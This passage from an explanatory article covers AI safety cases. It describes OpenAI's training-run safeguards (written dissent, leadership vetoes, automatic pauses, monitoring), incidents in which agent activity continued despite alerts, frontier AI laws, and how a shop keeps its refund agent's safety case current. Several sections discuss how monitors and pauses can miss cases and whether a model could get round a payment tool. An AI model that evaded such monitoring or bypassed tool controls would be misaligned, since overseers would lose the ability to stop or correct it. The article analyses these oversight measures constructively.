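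1. The team responsible for a training run sets out why the run is safe, covering alignment, isolation and monitoring.
2. Another team member writes a dissent, which looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to answer it.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run.
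4. Internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors get enough access to check it.
5. During the run, training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. If a new problem might invalidate the case, such as a newly found security flaw, OpenAI starts a plan to pause every affected run.

OpenAI would also keep tamper-proof records of agents' activity and publish its findings after serious incidents. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, adds that the company wants to be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model so that it can remove the effects of the model's outputs. OpenAI was still implementing these measures when it published them.

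The written dissent directly addresses what went wrong with the Nimrod, because somebody has to read the case closely enough to attack it. Its value depends on whether that person can be blunt. Soon afterwards, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, including a co-leader of its safety cases programme and METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny wrongdoing and write that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. They also urge OpenAI to keep its promise to give outside auditors ongoing access similar to an employee's. This is their side of a dispute, but the fear they describe would weaken written dissents whatever the reasons for the dismissals.

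The leaders with vetoes all work for the company too. OpenAI wants their performance reviews to cover the safety case and the response to incidents. This gives them a reason to prevent incidents, but possibly also a reason to classify a borderline one as minor.

The automatic pause applies only to unanswered alerts, so it can miss cases where someone responds but the activity continues. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a stricter expectation that, for the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. But in the DNS incident on 20 September, the work continued for two and a half hours even though a person began checking within minutes. The automatic pause might not have stopped it, because someone had answered the alert. OpenAI's newer pause for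 models that reach the internet would cover such a case. The company can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to 日本時事新聞, so any long delay is now more likely to come from deciding to halt the model than from the halting mechanism.

Monitoring also has to cover the right activity. Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on internal use and frontier training runs, and did not monitor every run in which models used tools. The expanded system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it monitors.

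### What the law requires

None of the main laws on frontier AI requires a full safety case. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks and to review it every year. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. OpenAI (2026) published a document in May to show how its practices align with SB 53 and the EU's code of practice.

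New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the New York law will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. If auditors only have to check that a developer followed its published procedures, they might not learn whether its model is safe.

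The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) comes closest to requiring a safety case. Signing it is voluntary, but it gives developers a way to show compliance with the AI Act. Before releasing a model that poses "systemic risk", signatories write a report for the EU's AI Office that justifies why the risks are acceptable. The report must also give the foreseeable conditions in which this justification would no longer hold, and the developer must update the report if something seriously undermines the justification. These are important parts of a safety case, but the code does not require a structured argument that connects each claim to its evidence. The developer can release the model without the AI Office's approval, whereas a British offshore operator needs the regulator to accept its safety case.

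In 2024, Buhl and colleagues recommended that governments consider using safety cases to assess compliance with future AI regulation. One obstacle is that a regulator needs standards to judge safety cases against. Feakins and colleagues point out that developers in other industries derive specific safety requirements from established regulations and standards, which frontier AI still lacks.

The shop has no duties under these frontier AI rules because it did not develop the model. It can ask its supplier for the published framework, but that will not contain evidence about refunds.

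### Keeping the argument up to date

A review covers one version of the system. When something changes, the shop has to work out which parts of the argument to reopen:

| Change | What the shop has to check again |
|---|---|
| The supplier updates the model | Test results, the monitor's miss rate, and whether the model can get round the payment tool |
| The agent gets a web browser | The system boundary, the list of hazards, and every claim that data can leave only by known routes |
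| The agent may approve larger refunds | The severity of a wrong payment, and therefore the limit |
| The shop opens in another country | The operating conditions, the tests, and whether the identity check works there |
| The app team makes one-time codes valid for longer | The evidence that the identity service stops impostors |
| Impostors become more common | The expected number of events, and how many impostors reach employees |

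If the shop can choose when to install model updates, it decides on the first four changes itself, so it can require a review before each one. It may not hear about the last two unless it looks for them.

In *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI*, Cârlan and colleagues (2024) propose automating part of this work. Developers would write some of the argument in a form that software can compare with the actual system. They would also attach *safety performance indicators* to particular claims. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, and crossing it means the claim may no longer hold. The software would then mark the parts of the argument that depend on that claim, and people would decide what to do. Cârlan and colleagues demonstrate the idea on a safety case about a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

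The refund agent's scaffold could compare the model version and the list of tools with the safety case every night. If someone had added a browser, the scaffold would disable it until a reviewer approved the change. An indicator could track how often the agent tries to pay without a token. These attempts fail and cause no incidents, but a sudden increase might mean that impostors have found a new story that fools the agent or that an update has changed the model's behaviour.

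Software can't check an assumption that nobody has written down. If the safety case never mentions the delivery agent, no indicator will respond when that agent gains the power to change email addresses. Automation could also bring back paper safety if a language model rewrites the argument after every change and employees approve the new text without reading it.

Maintaining the argument can take more work than building it. If the supplier releases a new model every month and the shop repeats its 300,000 test tasks each time, it will run 3.6 million test tasks a year to support 1,000,000 real ones. It could instead install only one update a year, if the supplier keeps the old version available. With the full token design, the limit depends mostly on the identity service, the payment and email tools, and the employees. After a routine update, the shop would mainly need to check that the new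 model cannot bypass those tools.
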